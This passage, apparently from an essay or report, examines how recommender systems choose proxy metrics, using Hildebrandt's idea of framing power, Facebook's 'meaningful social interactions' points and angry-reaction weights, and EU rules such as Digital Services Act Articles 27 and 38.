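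Viewers' own choices account for some of the partisan viewing on YouTube. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared bots that followed the viewing paths of real users with bots that followed only the recommendations. The users' own paths were more partisan, whether the recommendation-following bots took their videos from the "up next" slot, the sidebar or the home page. The gap grew after a burst of partisan viewing. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations alone were not pulling these users towards partisan content at the time. But because bots have no opinions to change, the comparison cannot measure how far earlier recommendations had shaped the users' tastes.

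These results weigh against large, rapid changes in political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about small changes that accumulate over years, because people in the Facebook and Instagram experiment already used those platforms and kept most of the same sources. Tastes in entertainment may also change more easily than political attitudes. For example, over roughly their first ten plays of a song, Deezer listeners became more likely to play it to the end, a mild and usually welcome change in preference.

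### Whether better metrics can help

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), Stray proposes that platforms monitor polarisation continuously and use the results to judge new features. One measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question about how warmly people feel towards a group. He adds that designers may eventually need to include such measures in the ranking objective, because a system that doesn't account for conflict could create it as a side effect. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray and four colleagues also hope for measures of well-being and objectives that users help to design.

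Hildebrandt cites Stray's paper as an example of the hope that improving metrics will fix the Goodhart effect, but thinks better metrics may make it worse. She argues that trying to create, predict and target people's preferences at once "will not work in the long run", however precise the mathematics becomes, because of adaptive anticipation.

The evidence so far is against her if she means that recommenders will lose their ability to predict behaviour. In early 2025, after many years of use, Netflix's recommendations still raised viewing well above what random ones would achieve. Companies retrain their systems often, so a model only has to keep up with people's adjustments, and the listeners studied by Cen and colleagues seemed willing to help it do so. Her claim is more convincing for a model that nobody updates, or for a plan to steer people towards fixed preferences over several years.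 She is also right about targets that creators can exploit.

Better metrics can in principle make matters worse, as she warns. A platform might replace the noisy score from the earlier example with one whose error variance is 0.25 instead of 1. Creators can exploit the new score, however, so one item in 10,000 gets 10 undeserved points. In a validation study on a random sample of items, the new score would look better, because it correlates with value at 0.89 and the old one at 0.71. But if the system picks the top-scoring item out of 10,000, that item's value averages 2.7 under the old score and only 1.4 under the new one.

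The example also supports monitoring, because designers who inspect the winners can find the fault and correct it. Some evidence suggests that extra measures remain useful for a long time: users whose feeds Facebook ranked without several quality measures were less active than everyone else two years later. This is evidence against the idea that a metric soon stops being useful as a target, although activity is itself a proxy. Kuaishou's test of satisfaction answers lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether the answers still reflect satisfaction once the ranking depends on them.

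Partnership on AI's workshop report says that using a metric as a goal changes its meaning, but that metrics are still indispensable on large platforms. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly, so that designers can see how opinions change as the algorithm adjusts. The panel would have to be large, because changes to ranking usually move measures like polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and reliably detecting even a 0.05 difference takes about 6,300 people in each group. Turning the answers into a ranking signal would be even harder, since a single post presumably has a far smaller effect than a change to the whole feed.

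The gap between thermometer ratings can also narrow for the wrong reason. Suppose people rate their own party at 80 and the other party at 20. The gap of 60 falls to 40 if they warm to the other party and rate it at 40, or if they lose faith in their own and rate it at 60. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* raises a similar worry about bridging systems, which favour posts that appeal across political divides. If such a system is optimised too strongly for agreement, it may reward campaigners for softening bad news about the climate and hide minority views.

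Stray's proposal is therefore safer if a platform uses the thermometer to check its ranking rather than to produce it. Even checking puts some optimisation pressure on the measure, because a team that keeps every change with a good result will keep some whose results were due to chance. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a trial with Meta in which Facebook's feed responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. That may be long enough for people to notice how their answers affect the feed and start answering differently. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the answers that guide the feed with answers that the ranking never uses.

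## Who chooses the proxy and who can contest it

Outside researchers can sometimes show that a platform's proxy has stopped working, but only the company can replace it. Hildebrandt calls the ability to choose the proxy a framing power. She makes the argument most briefly in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture* (2022), the slides for a talk at a conference on AI in finance.

### The argument in steps

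The slides start from the claim that what matters to people is not computable. People can still substitute a computable proxy for it, and they can do so in different ways. Whoever chooses among these ways decides what the system registers and whose options it shapes. When people mistake the proxy for what it stands for, they stop noticing that anyone made a choice, and the consequences look inevitable.

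Her example is justice. To calculate with it, someone has to replace it with something narrower, such as fairness, and then with something that can be compared, such as the size of each person's share. Income is the easiest share to count. By that measure, two people with the same income are equally well treated, even if one spends half of hers on care for a disability.

Hildebrandt compares a proxy to a map, which helps people find their way because it leaves out most of the landscape. A driver's map may show only roads. A walker who mistakes it for the whole landscape will conclude there are no footpaths, and won't think to ask who left them off.

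Her opening claim that nothing important could ever be computed is stronger than her argument requires. She needs only two defensible proxies that lead to different results, with nothing in the data to decide between them. The three invented videos meet this condition, because whoever chose the target also chose the video.

People other than a system's designers can frame it. Hildebrandt describes a medical system trained on records of how doctors treated their patients. Doctors document treatment with insurance codes, often choosing a code that gets the treatment paid for. Developers who read those codes as diagnoses are using categories created for billing.

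### Who pays for the recommendation

In the slides for another talk, *RecSys and the Issue of Proxies* (2022), Hildebrandt asks who chooses the proxies for relevance, and why they express relevance in terms of preferences. She answers in economic terms that a recommender may serve advertisers and sellers, the sites that host recommendations, the intermediaries between them, and the people who see the results. A recommendation can be relevant to one of these groups and useless to another. Where users pay nothing, she expects the system to favour lucrative preferences and to strengthen those preferences by catering to them.

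Suppose a viewer enjoys repair videos and shopping videos equally, but advertisers pay twice as much to appear beside the shopping videos. A system that ranks by expected revenue will mostly show her shopping videos. The viewing log used to train next month's model will then contain mostly shopping videos, which will look like good evidence that she prefers them.

Cobbe and Singh (2019) write in *Regulating Recommending* that recommending earns money by delivering targeted advertising, which advertisers pay for directly, and by keeping people on the service, which protects that income. Netflix wants its customers to keep subscribing, and Amazon wants its customers to keep buying from it. Hildebrandt accepts that a subscription service differs from an advertising platform, but thinks both are prone to the same bad incentives if they rely on behaviourist assumptions.

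She also doubts that behavioural targeting works as well as its sellers claim. She reports that the *New York Times* stopped behavioural advertising in Europe when the EU's data protection law took effect, and that its advertising revenue then rose. Procter & Gamble cut its digital advertising and reported reaching 10% more people. These are anecdotes, and a newspaper's revenue can rise for many reasons. But if she is right, platforms must be worse at shaping preferences than her economic premise suggests. The two views are consistent only if the premise is about what companies are paid to attempt, since a platform can profit from selling influence as long as advertisers believe it works.

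Someone would still have to choose what a recommender maximizes even if there were no profit motive. Boutilier and colleagues also imagine giving their all-knowing recommender the power to make any creator produce anything. It might move a jazz musician to pop music because that raised the total value to users. They point out that this total leaves out the costs and benefits to creators, so someone has to decide whether the musician's own wishes count.

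### How a team arrives at a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data-science team and follows a project on car loans for customers who needed special financing. Passi and Barocas found that the team's definition of its problem was "always negotiated and elastic", whereas Hildebrandt's argument can suggest that a single person picks the proxy. They also found that people rarely worked out the definition with explicit moral considerations in mind.

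Guides for data scientists tend to place problem definition in a project's first phase, when managers explain their goals and analysts turn them into something a model can predict. Passi and Barocas argue that the available data and methods also affect which questions people ask, so a team changes its objective to suit its data as well as the reverse. Project managers, product designers and business analysts help define the problem alongside the data scientists.

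They illustrate the stakes with hiring. An employer may want personable sales staff, but personability is hard to measure and sales figures are easy to obtain, so the employer predicts sales instead. Several targets might serve the business equally well, yet one could exclude far more applicants from some group than the others do, even if nobody intends it.

Passi and Barocas also discuss American universities that use data to decide on financial aid. A $20,000 scholarship could cover full tuition for one poor student. Split into four, it might attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. One could say that the university asked a bad question and got a correct answer, or that data mining encouraged it to ask that question. Passi and Barocas think both readings leave out the work in between, when people decide what counts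 as a good student and how to weigh quality against cost.

Their fieldwork supports Hildebrandt's view that the choice of proxy matters and is easy to overlook. It also shows why it can be hard to tell who holds power over that choice. When a target emerges from a dozen meetings and a shortage of data, it may not have been chosen by any one person. Still, some people in those meetings can veto a change, while the people it affects usually can't. Car lending is very different from recommending videos, so the argument needs to be tested on a recommender.

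### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Leaked documents later revealed much of the reasoning behind the ranking change.

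Zuckerberg said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. According to the documents, the company also acted because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually stop using the service (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, *Wall Street Journal*). CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company drew up the plan quickly that December.

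No log records whether a conversation meant anything to the people in it, so Facebook gave points to actions instead.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then applied multipliers to the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 80 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments would score 80 + 50 + 60 = 190. A quarrel about immigration with 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 10 significant comments would score 10 + 100 + 300 = 410. Facebook used the points to measure the success of the change and organised the feed to produce as much of this interaction as possible.

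Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report on KVIA's website. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction, and Facebook used their answers to adjust how it weighted relationships. This is more checking than Hildebrandt's account of designers would suggest. But because the survey asked about giving and receiving feedback, it could not show whether people wanted to see other people's quarrels in their own feeds.

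### What the company found

By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed a slower decline in comments and mostly better figures for daily active users. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many people said their feeds had got worse.

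Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that autumn. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 240,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but the complaint is more telling because it was about a kind of post that was succeeding.

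Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These parties had a stake in the matter, and Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that divisions in society had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. But the company's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded.

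A team responsible for content quality proposed remedies, including removing a boost for posts that seemed likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of users. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to go further. By her account, he was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the score under criticism, so a remedy for its problems could launch only if it did not materially reduce the score.

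### The value of an angry face

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, uses internal documents to reconstruct how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The stated reason was that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. The company also often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video, for instance, could receive up to 600 times the usual weight. Because these weights were meant to promote products, they are weak evidence of what users value.

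An angry reaction might mean that a reader shared the author's anger or that she objected to the post. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged users to press it to show dislike. The system counted the reactions of users who took his advice as a reason to show them more such posts, although they were asking for fewer.

Staff suspected early on that rewarding controversial posts would let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Some employees wanted to reduce the weight given to angry reactions. Others replied that anger was a core human emotion, or that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that provoke it. Executives rejected a worldwide change at the last minute that year, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won.

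The weight fell from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020 and to zero that September, when the weights of "love" and "sad" rose to two. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity did not change.

Critics of the coverage pointed out that "love" had carried the same weight as "angry". Reason (2021) noted that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. If those reactions earned five points each and 63 billion likes earned one point each, "angry" would supply less than 2% of the points from the three buttons. Facebook's formula clearly did not promote anger in general, but anger could count for much more on individual posts. If a post about vaccines gets 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions, anger supplies five sixths of those points. This may explain how "angry"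 could have a noticeable effect on misinformation despite its small overall share.

### How far the case supports Hildebrandt

The history supports her claim that one purpose can be made computable in different ways. Facebook kept "meaningful social interactions" as its stated goal while reducing the weight of an angry reaction from five times that of a like to zero, and this changed the content of people's feeds.

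The Facebook case gives less support to her claim that people hide the choice from themselves by mistaking the proxy for what it stands for. Facebook's employees argued for years about what an angry reaction meant, and they knew that people had chosen its weight and could change it. Outsiders did not know this, because the company kept the weights secret and told a news site in 2017 that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". When a company understands its proxies but keeps them secret, the effect on users can be the same as that of the mistake she describes.

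The evidence for her economic premise is also mixed. Concern about losing engagement helped prompt the change and delayed attempts to correct it. But Facebook accepted a fall in time spent, and it lost no activity when it finally stopped counting angry reactions. The old weight had lasted three years without being lucrative. Some bad proxies probably last because replacing them requires people to agree on better ones.

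### Objections

Every measure, including a thermometer reading or a school exam, uses a proxy that frames what it measures. Hildebrandt's point that computation needs proxies may therefore seem trivial, but her argument also concerns the power that comes from choosing them. That power depends on how far the available proxies disagree. A shop whose customers search for a particular size of screw has little room for framing, because clicks, purchases and survey answers would all favour the same screw. Clicks, minutes and surveys disagree about the three videos, and Facebook's weights mattered most for posts that drew many comments or angry faces.

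Hildebrandt objects to framing that the people affected can't see or dispute, not to framing in itself. In her slides, she says that EU law also frames choices, with the legislature framing those of companies. In her view, legal rules differ because they are public, written in ordinary language and open to challenge. A company could in principle meet her objection without finding a perfect proxy.

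Competition can limit what designers do, because users can leave, but leaving is another behavioural signal that someone has to interpret. A Facebook employee said in a training video that people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them", and a decline in activity did lead the company to change its proxy. Yet a data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined".

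The threat of leaving gives users only limited protection. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people quit only when a feed is worth nothing to them, so a platform can remove most of the feed's value before it loses anyone. Hildebrandt argues that users of a dominant platform do not know which recommendations they are missing. Competition may make matters worse if companies adopt manipulative designs for fear that rivals will otherwise push them out of the market. Publishers had even less choice than users. Topix, a site for local news forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and its former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

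A practitioner might reply that teams follow test results whatever anyone intends, but a test needs a measure of success. When Zuckerberg made a remedy conditional on its effect on MSI, the test rested on a decision about which losses would count. Framing power is still a poor guide to blame, because the people who hold it may not foresee its effects. Nobody at Facebook seems to have set out to make politics nastier, and James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

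Most of the people who contested Facebook's proxy had unusual access to the company. Peretti emailed a Facebook official, Republican leaders met executives in June 2018 to complain that the new ranking hurt conservatives, and political parties in Poland and Spain spoke to the company's researchers. Ordinary users had only the reaction buttons, one of which counted against their wishes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

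The EU's main law on the subject is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text. An earlier draft, quoted in Hildebrandt's February 2022 slides, would have required more of platforms.

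| Draft Article 24a | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|
| The most significant criteria | The most significant criteria |
| The relative importance of the parameters | The reasons for their relative importance |
| "what objectives the relevant system has been optimised for" | No equivalent |
| The role of users' behaviour, if any | No equivalent |

The missing line about objectives matters because a platform can disclose which records its system uses without disclosing what it uses them to predict. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. Suppose a video platform states that it relies mainly on watch history because past viewing is the best guide to people's interests. That statement could be true whether the platform uses watch history to predict clicks, minutes or survey answers, and so whether it recommends video A, C or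 B.

The draft might not have solved this, because it left trade secrets protected and a company could have answered the question about objectives with a slogan. Facebook publicly announced its objective in January 2018, but anyone who wanted to dispute the ranking also needed to know that a comment could count for thirty likes and an angry reaction for five, and that the company judged remedies by the same score. X's published code shows that a platform can disclose at least its weights.

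Political parties worked out what Facebook's formula rewarded by watching which posts did well, and they adapted to it. This weakens the reason Facebook has often given for keeping such details private, which is that people with bad intentions would exploit them. The secrecy did make it harder for journalists and researchers to explain what was happening.

Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling, which roughly means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's interests and behaviour. This lets a user avoid inferences from her own log but not choose a different target. For example, a list of the posts with the most clicks nationwide would still rank by clicks, yet it would seem to satisfy the rule because it needs no profile of the reader.

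These platforms must also consider their algorithms when they assess and reduce risks to society, give regulators and approved researchers access to data, and pay for an independent audit every year. These duties could affect the choice of proxy more directly than Article 27 does, because a regulator can ask why a company weights comments so heavily. Much depends on how people apply the rules, as Verfassungsblog (2023) said of Article 27. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the Act's effect will depend more on the bodies that oversee it than on the existence of its transparency rules.

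Others think disclosure is the wrong remedy. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) criticise the Act for relying mainly on transparency to deal with distorted competition and ideological bias. In a master's thesis, *Autonomy in the Age of Transparency*, Votta (2026) argues that transparency burdens users with information without changing who has the power to design the system. That seems right about notices to users, who may learn that watch history matters but can do little with the information. The argument is less persuasive about data given to regulators, who can act on it.

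### Other legal routes

Hildebrandt places more hope in data protection law. Most of the behavioural records that feed a recommender count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because a company can usually link them to a person. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using them, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and she warns that it cannot assume it has either. It must also use the data only for stated purposes. These rules mainly restrict inputs, so a platform with valid consent could still train on clicks even if its users would prefer it to train on something else.

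She also expected much from the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when she wrote. Its strictest requirements concern high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, insurance and policing, so they are more likely to apply to software that ranks job applicants than to a feed of recommended videos.

Sellers and creators also have an interest in rankings. An earlier EU regulation on platforms' relations with businesses required platforms to explain how they rank, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that those rules exist purely to protect business users. A small shop can use them to learn why it appears on the fourth page, but the explanation doesn't give it a say in the ranking formula.

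In 2019, Cobbe and Singh took a different approach, proposing that the law regulate how platforms recommend content rather than the content itself, which would interfere less with free expression. European law shielded platforms from liability for material that they merely transmitted, cached or hosted. Cobbe and Singh argue that recommending is none of these, because the platform selects the content and decides who sees it. A conspiracy video with forty viewers is hardly a public problem, but it may become one if a recommender sends it to millions alongside similar videos.

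Their approach would make companies answer for the results of a proxy, so outsiders could object to it without knowing the formula. Deciding which results count would be difficult, because a court can more easily tell whether a post is defamatory than whether a ranking gave too much prominence to ten thousand lawful posts. Companies afraid of liability might also recommend less political material overall.

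### Profiling the profilers

People can also study a recommender without the company's help, which Hildebrandt calls counter-profiling. In a 2009 report, she and her colleagues distinguished tools that rely on a company to disclose information from tools that let people infer from the outside how a system treats them. The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations and the audit of Twitter's timeline took the outside approach.

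Researchers at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook using records that volunteers donated of the adverts they saw. The researchers compared these records with the library of adverts that Facebook publishes and found that many adverts were missing from the library. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in 2020 and later closed their accounts. In 2021 it changed its website's code, which made sponsored posts harder to identify.

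AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, studied Instagram's feed in a similar way, using a plug-in that volunteers installed. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service and data protection law. Hildebrandt considers both claims debatable at best, since the volunteers had agreed to take part and the plug-in immediately deleted other people's content. AlgorithmWatch stopped the project in 2021 because it could not afford a legal fight with such a large company. It then asked the European Parliament to protect this kind of research, and to extend that protection to journalists and civil society groups as well as academics.

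The Digital Services Act's rule on access for approved researchers partly answers that request. However, the company supplies the data, which may be incomplete. The New York study found gaps in Facebook's library only because it could compare the library with an independent record. Independent records are limited too, because people who install a research plug-in are unlikely to be typical users. A regulator would therefore benefit from having both kinds of data.

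A complete record of a feed is not enough to identify its target. An auditor who infers a company's goal from its recommendations faces the same problem as a recommender that infers a person's goals from her clicks. If the invented platform always shows video A, it may be ranking by clicks alone, or by clicks and minutes with any *k* below 0.30. Experiments with bots can rule out some explanations, but it would have been very hard to recover Facebook's weights from its feed, and the public learned them from leaked documents instead.

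### Feeds that users set

The simplest way to contest a proxy is to switch it off. When Cobbe and Singh surveyed popular sites in 2019, Facebook and Twitter let users choose a chronological feed but Instagram did not. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms in the EU to offer some alternative.

Participants at Partnership on AI's workshop heard that hardly anyone uses such controls. That is poor evidence that everyone else is content with the default, because people may not know about a control, may be unable to find it or may dislike the only alternative. A chronological feed, for example, does little for users who want fewer quarrels but still want help finding good posts.

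Defaults affect far more people than optional settings do, as Meta's test with hidden like counts showed. The size of the effect may differ for feed order, which matters more to most people than like counts. Even so, a rule about which feed people see first would probably change more feeds than a rule about which options they can find in the settings. A lawmaker who set that default would also be exercising framing power, and would need a reason to think that it left most users better off.

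Users could have more choice if other companies supplied the ranking. Alexandria already lets people reorder their X feed by the values they select, but as a browser extension it can only rearrange posts that X has sent. A full replacement would need access to the platform's stock of posts, and some legal scholars think the interoperability rules in another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could help create a market for such services. Each service would need its own proxy. A service that learned only from behaviour would probably favour much the same posts as the platform, as Kleinberg and colleagues concluded about their hypothetical plug-in. It would do better if it could persuade its customers to answer questions, and people who had made the effort to choose a recommender might be more willing than most.
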